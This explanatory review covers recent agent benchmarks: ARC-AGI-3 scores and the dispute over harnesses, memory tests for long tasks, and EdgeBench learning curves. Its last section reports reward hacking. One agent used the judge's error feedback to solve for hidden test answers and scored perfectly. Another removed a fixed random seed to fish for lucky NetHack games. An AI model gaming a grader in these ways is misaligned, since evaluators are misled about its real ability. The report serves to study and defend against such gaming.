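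This program finished a median of 30 of the 52 levels over five runs, 16 of them in the secret games. In the official contest it finished only 12 secret levels because a bug made it reset the game repeatedly, but it still placed third. The program has no representation of a goal and carries nothing it learned on one level over to the next. So an agent can finish a level without inferring the level's goal.

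The preview contest ranked entries by levels finished and used the number of actions only to break ties, which suited a search that could make up to 96,000 moves per game. The launch rules don't suit it, because they limit an agent's actions based on how many people take. On the sixth level of one game, VC33, people take about 50 actions, so an agent would have to stop after about 250. The search also works only if the same action in the same state always has the same result and everything that matters is visible. Even in games that meet these conditions, it failed on levels with very many states, including LS20 from the third level on.

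### From 0.5% to 100%

When the full test opened in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation argued that difficulty reading the grids was not what kept scores low. Researchers at Duke University had designed a harness around a few public games. With it, the same model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game. On another, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

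The scores below are for the 55 private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models.

| 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | official |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% | official |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | official |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | not specified |
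| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | not specified |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | not specified |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | not specified |

ARC Prize's running table lists one score per model. GPT-6's score there, 99.95%, matches its Provider Adapter result, so the October and November scores may also come from adapters. Those scores are not evidence that the models would do as well on the Standard harness.

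Scores on the older puzzles are a poor guide to scores on the games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. It may lack the ability to explore, or its developers may have trained it on puzzles and not on games. The harness may also have made the games harder than necessary, which was OpenAI's complaint about its own results.

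### The argument over memory

In July, OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. It found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes it had written with them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 42 grids at a time, and probably fewer.

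OpenAI reran the public games with two of its own features switched on. One keeps the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old parts of the conversation instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation replied that its official scores use a standard setup without any provider's special settings to keep the comparison fair.

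By September, the foundation was reporting results from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model decides what to write in the notes it carries forward. The Provider Adapter lets a model use the memory features its developer built. Astra's features keep its hidden reasoning between actions and compact long conversations.

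ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. If that setting really leaves no hidden reasoning to preserve, most of the gain at that setting must have come from how the adapter handles the game's history.

The adapter was also cheaper. Its best run, which scored 99.9%, cost about $18,800, or $342 per game, while the best Standard run cost about $26,100. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus the bonus for finishing.

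TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. On the same kind of harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

TNW's headline is exaggerated, though. The adapter doesn't contain rules, strategies or hints for the games. Everything it preserves about a game comes from the game or from Astra's own work on it. This makes it very different from the Duke harness and from a harness called PRO-LONG, in which Astra could run code. Astra used this ability to write a maze solver for one game, add programs for combat and moving patrols, and write another to check its predictions against what it saw. The foundation treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools,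 because its human testers had no tools.

The 99.9% score measures Astra together with its memory, which seems right for testing whether it can learn an unfamiliar game, since a person who plays LS20 doesn't forget her reasons after every move. The Standard harness also requires Astra to decide what to write down for a reader who will remember nothing else. That ability is useful, but Astra is weaker at it than at the skills needed to play. The Standard score is still better for comparing companies, because the adapter uses features that outsiders can't inspect and that differ between developers.

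Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the harsher criticism that Astra's record scores rely on "heavy prompt optimization". The foundation's description of the adapter mentions memory features but no special prompting. A more serious worry is that OpenAI might have trained Astra on many similar games. Nobody outside the company can rule this out, and tests with either harness would not detect it.

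OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model saturates ARC-AGI-3, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people may one day look back on Astra as the point when artificial general intelligence (AGI) was created. ARC Prize agrees that Astra passed the human standard for efficiency. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even once they could win, but it found that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as people do once it understands a game. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, however. The games are deterministic and share a narrow format, and each has a fixed goal.

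### What players think while they play

A list of moves doesn't show whether someone who keeps pushing a block is testing an idea, carrying out a plan or stuck. To find out, Liu and colleagues paid people to think aloud while playing the 25 public games. They analyzed 144 completed games by 64 people and compared them mainly with 119 successful runs by models with elaborate harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling, and the researchers checked samples by hand. Of 100 labels marking when a player had understood a rule, 97 were correct.

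Rough descriptions of the rules appeared in 50% of the human games and 14.3% of the models' games. For example, one player said that an enemy followed her path, without saying how far behind, and this was enough for her to lead it on a detour. The models often recorded exact figures, such as a patrol's turning points or a movement of six pixels.

People also explored more often without a particular idea in mind. This open-ended exploration made up 40.6% of their information-seeking actions, compared with 10.7% of the models'. In both groups, about half of the information-seeking actions tested a specific hypothesis. The difference in open-ended exploration may be smaller than it looks, because 35.5% of the models' information-seeking actions were labeled as mixed, a category that hardly ever applied to people.

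The models recorded 593 false beliefs about the rules, compared with 15 for people, and corrected about three-quarters of theirs. The true difference is probably smaller, because the models wrote out their beliefs in notes and code, where mistakes are easy to find, while people often said only "oh" and moved on.

The comparison also leaves out people who gave up, and the researchers had told participants to care more about explaining themselves than about finishing quickly. It works least well for Astra, the strongest system, which finished 12 of the 25 public games on the Standard harness and all 25 with the adapter. Its public records show that it recognized 77.5% of the main rules on the Standard harness but only 41.2% with the adapter. More of its reasoning was hidden with the adapter, so the lower figure almost certainly doesn't mean that it understood less.

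### Is finding the win condition the same as setting a goal?

The study also recorded 57 moments when a person didn't know a level's goal and 83 when a model didn't. In 79 of those 83, the model had at least one possible goal in mind. In one game, for instance, a model considered whether the goal was to line up a shape with a target or fit it into a template, then used the game's responses to find out.

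The best argument for the foundation's term "goal-setting" is that nobody had given the model a list of possible goals, so it had to invent them. Players also invent smaller goals along the way. One of Astra's plans was to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to length 2 and then shorten the first. Each step has its own test of success, and no designer had told Astra to aim for any of them.

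But the model's candidates were guesses about a rule for success that the designer of each level wrote before the agent arrived. In the notation of Colas and colleagues, that rule fixes the measure of progress $R_g$, and the agent has to find a representation $z_g$ that fits it. If the agent guesses wrong, the level doesn't end. The smaller goals in Astra's plan also depended on the designer's rule, since Astra had reason to pursue them only while they helped it win.

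ARC-AGI-3 rewards an agent for inferring the game's goal and would penalize it for acting on goals it had set for itself. If a designer changed only the win condition of a level, a good player would discover the change and play differently. A player with its own goal, such as arranging the blocks in a pattern it liked, would have no reason to play differently and would score badly on both versions.

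*ARC-AGI-3* says that the agent chooses a target using its "own intrinsic drive" and clues from the environment, but the paper's conclusion calls the same ability "goal inference". In September, ARC Prize described it more accurately as identifying target states "with only sparse rewards".

In one respect, inferring the goal is easier in these games than in most other situations. The next level starts when the agent reaches the right state, so the agent knows for certain that it has found the goal. A cook guessing what her host meant to make for dinner gets no such signal, and might serve the wrong dish without ever finding out.

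## Remembering over long tasks

Memory explains much of GPT-6 Astra's gain from the Provider Adapter on ARC-AGI-3. But "memory" covers several abilities, and a system can be good at one and poor at another.

### Four demands on memory

The simplest demand on memory is to recall a stated fact. The second is to replace a fact once a later statement makes it out of date. The third is to track a hidden state, which keeps changing without anyone stating its current value. The fourth is to notice that a lesson learned long ago applies to a new situation that doesn't mention it.

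Suppose a long conversation contains four diary entries. On Monday, Ana puts the spare key in a blue tin. On Tuesday, she puts the tin in her desk. On Wednesday, Ben swaps the contents of the blue tin and a red one. On Thursday, he takes the red tin to the office. A model can say where Ana put the key by finding Monday's entry. If Ana asks where the key is now, a model that used only the first two entries would say it is in her desk, when it is actually at the office. No entry mentions both the key and the office, so the model has to update the key's location using entries that don't mention the key. A search for "key" would return only Monday's entry, making a wrong answer more likely.

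If Ben writes on Friday that the key is under the mat, the problem is much easier, because the model only has to prefer the newest statement. Reusing a lesson is a different problem. When Ana can't find her passport a month later, it would help if the model remembered that Ben moves things around, but nothing in her question refers to the tins.

### Questions about long conversations

*LongMemEval* (2024) introduced a benchmark that tests chat assistants on histories of many separate sessions with a user. Its questions cover five abilities. An assistant might have to give the name of the user's dog (information extraction), count the trips she mentioned in different sessions (multi-session reasoning), work out which trip came first (temporal reasoning), or give her new address instead of the old one (knowledge updates). The fifth ability is abstention, or saying that the history doesn't contain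 the answer. Both commercial assistants and models with long context windows did substantially worse when they had to rely on long histories.

The researchers checked whether a system found the right part of the history as well as whether it answered correctly. This matters because an error in storing the history, searching it, or reading what the search returned can lead to a wrong answer. Three changes to the memory system improved both the searches and the answers. The first stored sessions in smaller pieces. The second added extracted facts to the labels used for search, so that a rambling message about vets and walks also turns up under the dog's name. The third used the time mentioned in the query, so that a question about last spring leads to entries from last spring.

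MemoryAgentBench, from *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025), turns existing collections of long texts, along with some new material, into conversations that the agent receives one turn at a time. The agent has to decide what to keep before it knows the question, so it cannot use the common shortcut of searching the full text for the answer.

*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) lists the four abilities the test covers as accurate retrieval, test-time learning, long-range understanding and selective forgetting. Some of the accurate retrieval questions require the agent to combine several facts. The test measures selective forgetting with counterfactual updates. For example, the conversation might say that a famous company has moved its headquarters to a city where it has never had an office.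 The agent can't get the right answer from its training, and if it names the real city, it has ignored the update. The memory systems in the original study ranged from keeping everything in the context window to separate memory programs with their own tools, and none mastered all four abilities.

These tests cover the first two demands well. Few cover the third, although the survey *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025) mentions an Episodic Memory Benchmark that includes tracking the state of people and things through a series of events. For the fourth, *MemBench* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates factual memory from reflective memory, which concerns conclusions drawn from the facts. It also distinguishes agents that take part in a conversation from those that only observe it.

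*MemoryArena* (2026) gives agents a series of tasks in which later ones depend on information from earlier sessions. The paper contrasts this with recall tests such as LongMemEval and MemoryAgentBench, and with most interactive tests, whose tasks are independent and fit into one session. An agent may correctly answer a question about an earlier session but fail to use that information when a task needs it. Tests that require an agent to act on what it remembers can detect this failure.

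### A maze that the player never sees

*AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (Potapov, 2026) gives language models an interactive version of the mazes that Potapov used to train small networks. The player knows the size of the grid and its starting cell but never sees a map. It moves up, down, left or right and reads a short description of what happened. To win, it has to find a key, use it to get the treasure from a chest, and leave through the only gap in the outer wall (the "monolith"). The number of steps is limited, and bumping into a wall uses one up.

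In the simplest mazes, a player can locate itself by counting its moves. Rivers make this harder, because a player who steps into one usually drifts two cells downstream without learning which way the water flows. Pits send the player to another pit.

A run in a five-by-five maze might begin with the agent in the middle row, second cell from the left. It moves right, into the centre of the grid, and learns that it has fallen into a river. The river can't flow left, because the agent has just come from that cell and it was dry. So if the river is straight, two cells of drift have taken the agent to the middle of the top, right or bottom edge. The agent then tries to go up and bumps into the monolith. Only the top edge fits, so in one extra step it has found both its position and the direction of the river.

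In the notation of the covered pot, the agent has to maintain a belief $b_t(s)$, the probability that the environment is in state $s$ given everything that has happened so far. After an action $a_t$ and a new observation $o_{t+1}$, the belief becomes

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto \Omega(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

The sum moves each possibility forward according to the rules of the maze, and the first factor removes those that don't fit the new observation. Each of the three edges might have a probability of one third before the bump, after which the top edge has a probability of 1. An agent that recorded only "I moved right" would place itself in the centre and put every later wall in the wrong place.

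The agent must also remember things it can't use yet. If it finds the chest before the key, it has to return to the chest later. In one of Potapov's harder mazes, a player can reach the key only by stepping into a river in the top left corner and then moving left twice. A player who wanders without planning would run out of steps.

Potapov first tested models that received the rules and a list of all their past moves and observations, and had no other memory. The figures below are percentages of 100 attempts at each type of maze. He considers half of each step limit a reasonable number of steps for a person, although he hadn't yet measured people's results.

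| Maze | Step limit | Random moves | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3, key and chest only | 70 | 24.3% | 11% | 65% | 79% |
| 4×4, key and chest only | 160 | 9.2% | 4% | 8% | 39% |
| 3×3, with rivers | 70 | 22.3% | 2% | 53% | 51% |
| 3×3, with pits | 70 | 24.8% | 23% | 36% | 42% |
| 5×4, with rivers and pits | 200 | 3.2% | 0% | 3% | 1% |

The limits are generous enough that a player moving at random solved a quarter of the smallest mazes. GPT-4o Mini did worse than the random player, probably because it repeated useless moves, while random moves eventually lead out of a corner.

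These are small, cheap models. In a few runs on the 5×4 mazes, the stronger GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 40%. When Potapov had them write notes to themselves before each move about where they were, what they had explored and what to do next, their success rates rose to 60% and 70%. The smaller models never succeeded in these mazes, even with notes.

Potapov concludes that the models don't work out this information internally while reading the history, even though the history implies it. Another possible explanation is that the notes gave the models an extra round of reasoning before each move and saved the result for the next one. The first version of the agent kept only moves and observations, so after each turn it may have discarded whatever the model had worked out about its position. OpenAI made the same complaint about the ARC-AGI-3 harness.

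### Text games generated for the test

*AgentOdyssey* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests memory in much larger worlds. A language model writes each text game by extending a human-written example with new places, objects, characters, recipes and rules. Programs then play the game to find errors, and people test it too. To exclude games that a model could play from general knowledge, the researchers ask models multiple-choice questions about each world in advance and discard the game if the models do too well.

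Players need memory in these games partly because they can hold only two objects and often have to leave something behind. In one illustrated run, the player drops some crystal ore on a balcony at step 257 to free a hand for making a key, and goes back for it at step 311. Each step takes ten minutes of game time, so the player has to remember the ore's location for nine hours. Some rules are also never stated. For example, enemies are stronger between midnight and one in the morning, which a player can learn only by noticing when it gets hurt. Players can write recipes on paper if they have a pen, but none of the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested did so.

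The main score is the number of stages completed in the game's central quest. Separate measures help explain it. After the game, the agent answers multiple-choice questions about the world, such as the recipe for a key, and about its own past, such as where it dropped something. The researchers also count the objects it picked up and the kinds of action it tried, and calculate how varied its actions were. If $p_i$ is the share of recent actions that were of kind $i$, out of $N$ available kinds, then

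$$AD = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i}{\log N}$$

An agent that uses every kind equally scores 1, and one that repeats a single action scores 0.

The table shows results for GPT-5 in a game called Remnant, which has 24 stages, 83 types of object and 22 kinds of action. Each agent had up to 500 steps, and only the memory system differed between rows. "Search" means that the harness stored every step and retrieved the few that seemed most relevant.

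| Memory system | Stages | Questions about the world | Questions about its past | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32% | 21% | 2 |
| Last 5 steps | 1 | 41% | 59% | 9 |
| Last 20 steps | 1 | 50% | 38% | 18 |
| Search, with written reflections | 1 | 41% | 73% | 0 |
| Search, plus last 5 steps | 2 | 57% | 47% | 13 |
| Full history, with summaries | 2 | 62% | 92% | 18 |
| Full history | 3 | 71% | 92% | 18 |

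Keeping the full history worked best in all six games that Zhang and colleagues tried. On average, GPT-5 completed 47.7% of a game's stages with its full history, 30.0% with search and the last five steps, and 24.1% with the last five steps alone. Most of these figures come from single runs, so the six-game averages are more reliable than a one-stage difference in Remnant.

Scores on the questions about an agent's past don't rank the memory systems fairly, because each agent is asked about what it did, and an uneventful run is easy to remember. The search agent with reflections got 73% of its questions right, but it had picked up nothing and used only eight kinds of action. Its diversity score was 0.10, while an agent that only alternated between two actions would score 0.22.

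Keeping everything is also expensive. If each step adds $k$ tokens and the model rereads the whole history every time, then over $n$ steps it reads

$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}\,k$$

GPT-5 used an average of about 52,000 tokens per step, or 26 million over the run, compared with 1.7 million for search plus the last five steps. A run ten times as long would need about a hundred times as many tokens, and its history would reach roughly a million tokens.

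Zhang and colleagues report that the human player completed 9 stages of Remnant, while the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 5. Memory explains only part of this gap. With its full history available, GPT-5 answered 92% of the questions about its own past, but it visited only 4 areas, compared with 10 for the human player. Its knowledge of the world grew little after step 300 because it had stopped exploring. In a simpler game, Mark, GPT-5 completed all 17 stages, as people do, in only 192 steps. The models that now lead ARC-AGI-3 are well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, so the gap in Remnant may have narrowed since.

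The researchers also tried storing experience in the network's weights, using Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. In Mark, it completed 7 stages when it could see its last few steps and also trained on its own experience as it played. Without the training, it completed 6, so the training may have made no difference. The trained model's accuracy on questions about the world fell from 9.1% before the game to 3.6% after. Guessing would score higher than 3.6% unless each question had more than 27 options, so the model had probably lost some of its ability to answer questions at all. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages a network's earlier abilities.

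### Discovering rules over hundreds of actions

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives agents three environments with hidden rules. In Mystery Grid, the agent walks over tiles marked with the letters A to E and has to work out what each one does. Stepping on D adds one point if the agent has at least 10 units of energy. Otherwise, it takes away two points and restores 10 units. To find this rule, the agent has to compare visits that may be dozens of steps apart and remember how much energy it had each time. In Sequence Exploration, the agent types pairs of letter sequences and infers five rules that transform them. The third environment is a genetics laboratory, where alien organisms have three copies of each gene.

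The agent has tools for running Python and keeping notes, and it can submit its conclusions only once. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, compares these conclusions with the real rules. An answer such as "sometimes +2, sometimes −1" scores nothing because it leaves out the condition that determines which value applies. A standard run averages more than 60 tool calls and 35,000 tokens, and the longest type of run averages more than 400 calls and 200,000 tokens.

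The best of the five models tested averaged 14.33 points out of 100, compared with 26.52 for 33 people. People also missed most of the rules. Their averages in the three environments were 25.88, 24.29 and 47.50. The simple mean of these is 32.6, and the overall average is perhaps lower because fewer people did the genetics task.

Luo and colleagues argue that models struggle with the length of these tasks more than with the reasoning. Their main evidence is an experiment that varied the number of letters in Mystery Grid, with no limit on how long GLM-4.5 could explore. The model scored 34.4% of the maximum with one letter, 14.1% with two, 9.4% with three, 7.0% with four and 5.6% with five.

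However, the maximum grows with the number of letters, so the percentage would fall even if the agent kept finding the same number of rules. Multiplying each score by the number of letters gives 0.34 rules per run with one letter and 0.28 with two, three, four or five. The agent also failed about two-thirds of the time with a single letter, when there was little to remember. These results could mean that the agent can find only the easiest rules, or that it submits its answer too early. Several models did stop early when they could choose. In the genetics laboratory, DeepSeek-V3 made about 12 tool calls, compared with 71 when the number of experiments was fixed.

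Luo and colleagues also sorted the mistakes in failed runs into eight types. Only one is a plain memory failure, such as forgetting a constraint or contradicting an earlier statement. The others are repeating useless actions, settling on an answer too soon, incoherent plans, misuse of tools, changing several things at once in an experiment, letting errors spread, and having a wrong or outdated picture of the environment. They attribute these mistakes to gaps in basic ability and to "in-context locking", in which an agent sticks to its first assumptions. As evidence of locking, they found that GLM-4.5's choice of words became more predictable during a run. That is weak evidence, since writing the same kind of report for a hundred steps would also make the wording more predictable.

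### Whether the model or the harness forgot

When an agent forgets something, the harness may have removed it from the context window, or the model may have overlooked it. The easiest way to tell these causes apart is to keep everything in the window. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025) describes a test that does this with 25 classic Infocom text adventures, which can take people more than 30 hours each. Models play for up to 500 steps, once with the official hints and once without, and score by reaching checkpoints. The full history can exceed 100,000 tokens.

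Models still misremembered their earlier actions. In *Zork I*, they claimed to have dropped a matchbook in the Studio when they had left it in the Atlantis Room. In *Wishbringer*, most of them climbed a cliff and then struggled to get down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had taken up. Those directions were still in their context window, so the models failed to use information they had. These failures are especially striking because the games are decades old and the models may have been trained on walkthroughs of them.

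Repeating useless actions is also mainly the model's failure. In *AgentOdyssey*, agents kept trying to enter areas that were closed during combat, even when they could see several copies of the error message. In TextQuests, models tended to repeat old actions more as their histories grew. A harness can make looping more likely by deleting the record of failed attempts, but restoring the record doesn't always stop it.

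Loss of detail usually starts with the harness. In *UltraHorizon*, the harness kept at most 200 messages and 128,000 tokens, discarding the oldest first. A tool call and its result take two messages, so near the end of a 350-call run the agent could see only about the last 100 calls. Allowing GLM-4.5 more steps often didn't help and sometimes lowered its score. Luo and colleagues attribute this to too much information, but the discarded messages could also explain it. Longer runs worked better when the conversation neared the limit and the harness cleared it and prompted the agent to reread its own notes.

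Summaries lose detail too, but they can help a model that handles long texts badly. In Remnant, GPT-5 scored nine percentage points lower on questions about the world when it used summaries. Qwen3-4B answered none of those questions correctly after playing with its full history, but 34% after playing with summaries.

When an agent uses an outdated fact, the source of the error depends on what information the model had. If a search returns an old address and misses the new one, the memory system is at fault. If the model has both addresses with their dates and still picks the old one, the error is the model's. Zhang and colleagues found this second kind of error in agents, which sometimes failed to update their beliefs even when the latest observation contained the correct information.

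An early mistake can persist despite all of these precautions if the agent writes it down. In one run in the genetics laboratory, DeepSeek-V3 crossed blue organisms with white ones and got blue and white offspring. It wrote that this "confirmed" incomplete dominance or co-dominance, in which an organism with both genes would show a blend or both colours. Blue actually dominates white completely, which fits the offspring better. The agent repeated the cross for dozens of steps and wrote almost the same note each time. The harness had stored its notes correctly, so the mistake was the model's. Clearing the conversation and rereading the notes would probably have made things worse, because the agent would have lost the results that contradicted them.

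## Measuring how fast agents learn from experience

Suppose two agents each spend twelve hours writing a program that plans delivery routes, and both finish with a score of 50. One agent scored 48 on its first attempt and the other scored 5, so only the second improved much while working. To tell them apart, a tester has to record the score throughout the run and plot it as a learning curve. Tests of recall don't show this improvement because they measure what an agent retained.

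*EdgeBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that Seed, a research group at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, built around learning curves. The benchmark has 134 tasks in six families, and an agent can work on each for at least 12 hours. The last column of the table gives the average score out of 100 for Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five models in the main study.

| Family | Tasks | Example | Opus 4.8 after 12 hours |
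|---|---|---|---|
| Science and machine learning | 39 | Reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal | 48.5 |
| Software engineering | 36 | Designing a processor | 67.4 |
| Optimization | 19 | Routing vehicles | 36.5 |
| Professional work | 19 | Auditing insurance claims for fraud | 47.0 |
| Formal mathematics | 13 | Writing a proof that a computer can check | 55.0 |
| Games | 8 | Playing NetHack, a dungeon game | 39.3 |

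For tasks where the designers recorded how long human experts take, the average was 57.2 hours and the maximum was 320. The designers left out mainly visual tasks, such as operating a program through its buttons and menus, because a low score on them could reflect poor image recognition instead of poor learning.

### Fast trials, slower verdicts and hidden snapshots

The agent works on an isolated computer that holds the task's files and a way to check its own work, such as tests, a simulator or practice data. In this fast loop, it can try something, look at the result and try again any number of times.

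To get an official score, the agent submits its work to a judge, a program on a separate computer that holds the hidden test cases. The judge returns a score and often more detail, such as error messages or scores for separate parts of the task. This loop is slower because the agent must wait between submissions, and grading can take a long time.

The harness also copies the agent's work at fixed intervals and has the judge score it, but never shows the agent those results. Without these snapshots, an agent that improved its program steadily for three hours before submitting it would appear to have made one sudden jump. The harness restarts agents that crash and stops agents from quitting early.

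In one run, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the published analysis of the first gravitational wave ever detected, starting from the detectors' raw data. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 224 submissions, only 27 of which raised it by at least 0.1 points. The biggest gain came between the fourth and fifth hours. The judge's marks showed that the weakest important part was the motion of the two merging black holes, which counts for 30% of the total. The agent concentrated on calibrating that part and raised its mark from 64.2 to 89.0, which added $0.3 \times 24.8 \approx 7.4$ points to the overall score.

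### A formula for the average curve

Individual curves vary a lot. Some rise steadily, while others stay flat for hours and then jump. But when the researchers averaged each model's curves over all the tasks, they got a smooth line that closely follows this formula:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

$S(t)$ is the average of the best scores reached by time $t$. $S_{\max}$ is the upper limit that the curve approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which the curve reaches half of $S_{\max}$, and $\beta$ controls how steeply the curve rises around $t_{\text{mid}}$.

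For example, if $S_{\max} = 60$, $t_{\text{mid}} = 2$ hours and $\beta = 1$, the score is $60/(1+1) = 30$ at two hours, $60/(1+\tfrac{1}{3}) = 45$ at six hours and $60/(1+\tfrac{1}{6}) \approx 51$ at twelve. The second six hours add only about six points. If $\beta$ were 2, the score would still be 30 at two hours, but lower at one hour (12 instead of 20) and higher at twelve (58 instead of 51).

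The curve is called a log-sigmoid because it forms a symmetrical S when plotted with time on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same width. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the score is 15 at 40 minutes, 30 at two hours and 45 at six hours, so tripling the time adds 15 points around the middle of the curve.

A small $t_{\text{mid}}$ doesn't necessarily mean that a model learns quickly, because the halfway point depends on the model's own ceiling. A weak model with a ceiling of 20 needs only 10 points to reach it. ByteDance's researchers describe the ceiling as what the model can attain over the period they fitted, and the model might exceed it in longer runs.

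### How well the formula fits

The main study ran five models three times on every task, for 12 hours each time. All five are older than the models that now lead ARC-AGI-3.

| Model | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

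The formula fitted every model's average curve with an $R^2$ of at least 0.997. In longer runs, the $R^2$ was at least 0.993 for four models over 28 hours on 80 tasks and for two models over 72 hours on 18 tasks.

These figures are less remarkable than they look. Each curve tracks the best score so far, so it can't fall, and the average of 402 such curves is bound to be fairly smooth. A formula with three adjustable parameters can fit many smooth curves that rise and level off. Even a formula with no ceiling, $S = a + b \ln t$, had a typical error of only 0.717 points on the 100-point scale.

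The researchers also fitted the formula to the first 6.5 hours and used it to predict the rest of each 12-hour curve. The typical error was below one point for every model. This is a better test of the formula because its predictions could have been wrong, but there wasn't much left to predict, since the models had earned 70–76% of their final scores in the first two hours. Assuming that scores would stay at their six-hour level would have given errors of between 2.0 and 4.5 points at hour 12. The formula improves on that assumption, mostly by predicting how fast the curve flattens.

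### Several explanations for the same curve

*EdgeBench* includes a theory of why the formula works. It treats each task as a network of small achievements in which each one makes others easier to reach. In software, for instance, a program that runs at all makes later debugging possible. If $x = S/S_{\max}$ is the share of the attainable score that the agent already has, the theory says that

$$\frac{dx}{d \ln t} = \beta\, x(1-x)$$

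Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on ($x$ is small), and slow at the end because little remains to be gained ($1-x$ is small). Solving this equation gives the log-sigmoid. The logarithm of time comes from the further assumption that each step up in difficulty multiplies how much the agent has to search.

Other S-curves fit almost as well. The log-sigmoid's typical error was 0.390 points, compared with 0.398, 0.402 and 0.404 for three alternatives. The researchers acknowledge that these differences are too small to decide between the curves, and say they prefer the log-sigmoid because of the mechanism behind it.

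The log-probit, the curve with an error of 0.398, can arise even if an agent never improves gradually at any task. An agent might score nothing on a task until it happens to find the solution, and then get full marks. If the tasks vary in difficulty, so that it solves them at widely different times, its average score over many tasks still rises smoothly. If the solution times follow a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale, the average follows the log-probit exactly. A good fit to an S-curve is therefore no evidence that earlier achievements helped with later ones.

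The theory also assumes that the tasks reach their halfway points at roughly the same time and progress at similar speeds. This assumption is hard to reconcile with a benchmark where some curves rise almost immediately and others stay flat until late in the run.

### Carrying on or starting again

An agent scored on its best attempt so far will eventually do well by luck if it makes enough attempts. To test whether experience helps beyond luck, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 spend 12 hours on 17 tasks in two ways. In one, it worked continuously and kept its files and all the judge's feedback. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, starting from nothing each time, and only the best one counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1.

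This is the strongest evidence in *EdgeBench* that agents do more than try repeatedly until they get lucky. But a restart erases the agent's work as well as what it learned. Some of the benchmark's software tasks require thousands of lines of code, and an agent that has to write them again every two hours may do worse even if it had learned nothing useful. A better control would let the restarted agent keep its earlier files but not the feedback it had received.

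Another experiment used a setup called the Ralph loop, in which the harness starts a fresh session of the model at least every two hours but keeps the files and a page of progress notes that includes the judge's feedback. On 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with the loop and 42.6 in one continuing session, while GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 with the loop and 26.1 without it. The loop scored higher on some tasks and lower on others, and a few GPT-5.4 averages came from fewer than three runs. Still, losing the conversation apparently did little harm on average when the files and notes were kept, so they may hold much of what an agent gains from experience.

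On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 also did better with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000, even though it could save files in both cases. The researchers conclude that longer context improves retention. But the advantage shrank from 5.8 points after two hours to 4.4 after twelve, and it should have grown if the main benefit were remembering things from many hours earlier. The larger window may just have let the model read more of the task's material at once.

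### Learning the task or learning the judge

An agent that receives detailed feedback can learn a test's answers instead of how to do the task, and its learning curve can still look excellent. During the benchmark's development, one agent was supposed to predict how fluid flows past a cylinder. The judge reported the size of its error on each hidden case. Over more than 400 submissions, the agent used these errors as equations to solve for the hidden answers, which it put in a table. It scored a perfect 1.000, while the best attempt that used physics scored 0.165.

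Luck caused a similar problem in NetHack. One agent removed the fixed random seed from its program so that its results would vary more, which gave it a better chance of an exceptional game. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484.

The researchers changed or removed the affected tasks, so the published results exclude these cases. They now limit how often agents can submit, give less revealing feedback, and test tasks that involve chance on several hidden seeds. They say these measures don't prevent every such strategy.

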